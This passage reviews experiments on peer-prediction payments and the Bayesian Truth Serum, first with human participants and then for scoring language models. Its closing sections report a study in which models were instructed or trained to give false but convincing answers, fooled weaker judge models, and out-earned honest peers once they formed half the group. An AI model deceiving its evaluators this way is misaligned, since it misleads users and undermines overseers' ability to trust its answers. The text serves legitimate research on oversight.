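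| Unanimity pays little, 4 players | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.15 | none |

In all four versions, answering honestly was a player's strictly best choice if the others were honest, yet almost no group ended up honest. Under the first table, about 46% of groups ended with everyone claiming M&M's. When every match paid the same, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, the more common candy, and players said afterwards that they had chosen it deliberately.

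The four-player payments used remedies like those in the section on equilibria, and they stopped groups from agreeing on one answer. But more than half of the players in the third version reported almost at random, and by the end of the fourth, about a quarter always claimed M&M's. Lying about a gummy bear in the fourth version cost players only two cents on average, even against honest peers, so the weak incentive may explain part of that result. It can't explain the results of the first two versions, where the gains were large.

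Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. This comparison is a little unfair to peer prediction, because the solo players couldn't see anyone else's claims and had nobody to coordinate with. Gao and colleagues also note that reporting a candy takes no effort, which favours the flat fee. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers showed players the payments but didn't point out the honest equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor probably would.

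### Telling people that honesty pays

Researchers testing the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, usually tell participants that honest answers score best without explaining the formula. Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this the "intimidation method". Such an experiment tests whether people believe the claim, and would give much the same result if the researchers used a different formula or none at all.

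People seem to believe that these payments reward honesty. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, showed 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of which did not exist, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants were told that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that *Science* had published it. The third of them with the highest scores won 25 dollars each. In the control group, a random third won the same amount. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

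On its own, the ten-cent payment made people claim to recognise more items, both real and invented. Participants who had heard about the serum claimed fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, whether or not they stood to gain ten cents from each claim. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire. The formula heavily penalised claims to recognise invented items, although it used no information about which items were invented.

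Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tested the method on large online samples. They asked people to flip coins or roll dice and report the results, and paid more for heads and for high numbers. Researchers know how often heads should come up, so they can measure lying in a group without identifying who lied. People exaggerated less when they were told about a truth-detecting algorithm and offered a 50-cent bonus for scoring in the top third. According to Lehmann, showing people their scores as they went along added little.

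The theory gives a reason to credit the announcement rather than the formula. As with the fishmonger's fish, one person's flip of a fair coin reveals nothing about anyone else's. Stochastic relevance therefore fails, and no payment based on other people's reports could have made an honest report of the flip strictly best.

Other experiments compare what people say they would do with what they do when the money is real. In one by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and 77% when it was hypothetical. Another group, which made hypothetical donations and heard about the serum, gave 47%. Barrage and Lee found that the serum helped less in votes on whether to fund a public good. About 40% voted yes when the vote counted, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and came with the serum.

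### Surveys where nobody knows the truth

In 2012, a team that included Prelec used the serum to ask academic psychologists about ten questionable research practices. The 2,155 respondents also estimated how many colleagues engaged in each practice and how many of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers promised some respondents that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early after getting the desired result, compared with 15.6% of the other respondents. For presenting a surprise finding as a prediction, the rates were 35% and 27%, and for falsifying data, 1.7% and 0.6%. Only the first two differences were significant at the stricter threshold the team used because it made ten comparisons.

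Lehmann points out that the serum makes honesty optimal only if everyone else is honest, yet the survey asked how many colleagues would deny what they had done, which presupposes that some people lie. A 2021 replication found similar admission rates, but neither survey had a way to check the answers. Higher admission rates probably still indicate more honesty, since few people would falsely admit to misconduct.

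Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, relied on the same reasoning and got the opposite result. They randomly assigned 877 people to a flat fee, the serum, or the serum with half of the bonus paid midway to build trust. They preregistered the prediction that people under the serum would agree more with socially undesirable statements, but those people agreed less. The early payment made no significant difference. They write that the result casts serious doubt on the serum as a remedy for socially desirable answers. Theirs was the second registered report to challenge the serum. The first, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, found no effect on answers to philosophical questions, although Schoenegger had earlier found significant effects on four of seven questions.

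The promise that honest answers earn the most can also be false. In one survey of energy experts that Lehmann discusses, forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, while a forecast of 26% to 50% earned a negative score. An expert who believed the middle forecast would have scored higher by giving either of the others. Paying only the top third or half of participants distorts the incentives further, for the same reason as the bonus for high scores in the first section.

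### Payments that people can follow

Only a few experiments test the payments themselves. Weaver and Prelec ran one version without any explanation, but participants could see their scores change after each answer. The participants became less likely to claim invented items as the survey went on, so some people can apparently learn from experience what the formula rewards.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee ran a cleaner test with their "peer betting" mechanism, which lets people bet on each other's answers. A bet on an answer makes money if more people choose that answer than the bet's price implies. The price plays the same role as the switching point in a payment table, so the designer still needs a rough idea of what people expect. The researchers explained the payments in full but never told participants that honesty was a good strategy.

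Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the correct one. Before answering, they could draw marbles from the correct box, but each draw required an unpaid task. According to Lehmann, people who bet on the correct answer did the most unpaid tasks, those who bet on one another did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. People who did more tasks also guessed better. In a second study, peer betting raised by 10% the share of people who admitted breaking infection-control guidance.

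Whether a payment is strictly truthful in theory therefore seems to predict effort better than honesty. Learning the truth took no effort in the candy game, and two-thirds of players on a flat fee reported it although they gained nothing by it. Marble players had to work to learn the truth, and a flat fee gave them no reason to. The evidence is thin, because a very similar mechanism made no difference to truthfulness in a separate experiment. The two games also differed in another way, since only the candy players met the same peers round after round.

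Explaining the incentives doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Belief Elicitation* studies a scoring rule paid out as a lottery, as Miller and colleagues had suggested for peer prediction. The researchers asked participants about a known probability, so nobody's pay depended on other people. When participants had clear information about the payments, their error rates exceeded 40% and only 15% consistently reported the truth. In peer prediction, people must also consider their beliefs about strangers when making a calculation they already find hard.

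Lehmann's review covers more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that nobody should yet adopt them in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. Lehmann attributes this to the mechanisms' complexity. If people can't see how their reports affect their pay, the payment can't change what they report, and researchers can't test the mechanism. Lehmann considers the pursuit of detail-free mechanisms misguided, because removing the designer's assumptions has usually made mechanisms harder to understand.

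That criticism applies more to the Bayesian Truth Serum than to Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-question rule, which takes one sentence to explain. Simpler payments in this family have had modest success. Lehmann cites a peer-grading scheme in a real class and a survey of online workers in which a version of the peer truth serum slightly but significantly improved the data. The participants there learned only the basic features of the payment.

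### Scoring one language model with another

Language models create a new use for these payments, because a model may know more than the people or programs that check its answers. Automatic checks usually have another model grade the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead adapted Schoenebeck and Yu's method, in which an expert forecasts one person's answer before and after seeing another person's.

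Several models answer the same question, and a separate small model acts as the expert. For each pair of answers, Carla's and Ben's, the payment to Carla is

log P(Ben's answer | Carla's answer) − log P(Ben's answer),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. If Ben's answer has probability 0.2 on its own and 0.4 once the expert has read Carla's, Carla earns log 2, or 0.69. Her score is the total over all the Bens and all the experts.

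The designer doesn't need the joint distribution of answers because the expert estimates it. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a page of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues show the expert a few earlier questions with Ben's and Carla's answers, then the new question and Carla's answer, and record the probability the expert assigns to Ben's actual answer. They repeat this without Carla's answers to get the other probability.

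Their first theorem assumes that all the models, including the expert, share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any model more. But the proof shows only that a lie never pays more, which makes the payments weakly truthful in the sense used here. Strict truthfulness would need a condition such as stochastic relevance.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, and their second theorem drops it. Each model's prior is now an independent draw from one population of priors. One bound, I, limits how strongly two answers can be associated, and another, L, limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. With probability 1 − δ, no model can then gain more than ε by lying, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

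16(I + L)/ε · log((I + L)/ε + A/δ),

where A is the number of possible answers. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, this requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results go well beyond what the theorem covers.

### Weak experts and stronger models

In most of the experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed some models to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then checked whether the scores distinguished the two groups. They used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. Scoring by a judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction scores still separated honest from deceptive answers when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The same pattern appeared with a model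 that had become misleading during ordinary training on human feedback.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted whether an answer was correct. The answers came from four models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, model as judge |
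|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong while the scores are continuous. Peer prediction does better with a small expert, while a judge does better when it is large. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the case alone and gains little from a witness, but a weak one depends on the witness, so a false statement harms its forecast more. This explains why the scores become less informative as the expert grows, but not why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers.

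Only the training experiment tests whether the payment changes behaviour. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy with an expert of only 135 million parameters, more than it did with a judge of either 135 million or 7 billion parameters. Training on the scores had little effect on models that had not learned to deceive.

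The scores tracked accuracy in some subjects but not in others. Their average correlation with accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where a model can't work out the answer by reasoning.

The results also depended on how many of the models were deceptive. In the training experiment, only one of the four models that supplied answers had instructions to deceive. In a separate test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies earned more than the honest ones once they made up half of the group. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still earned more when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.
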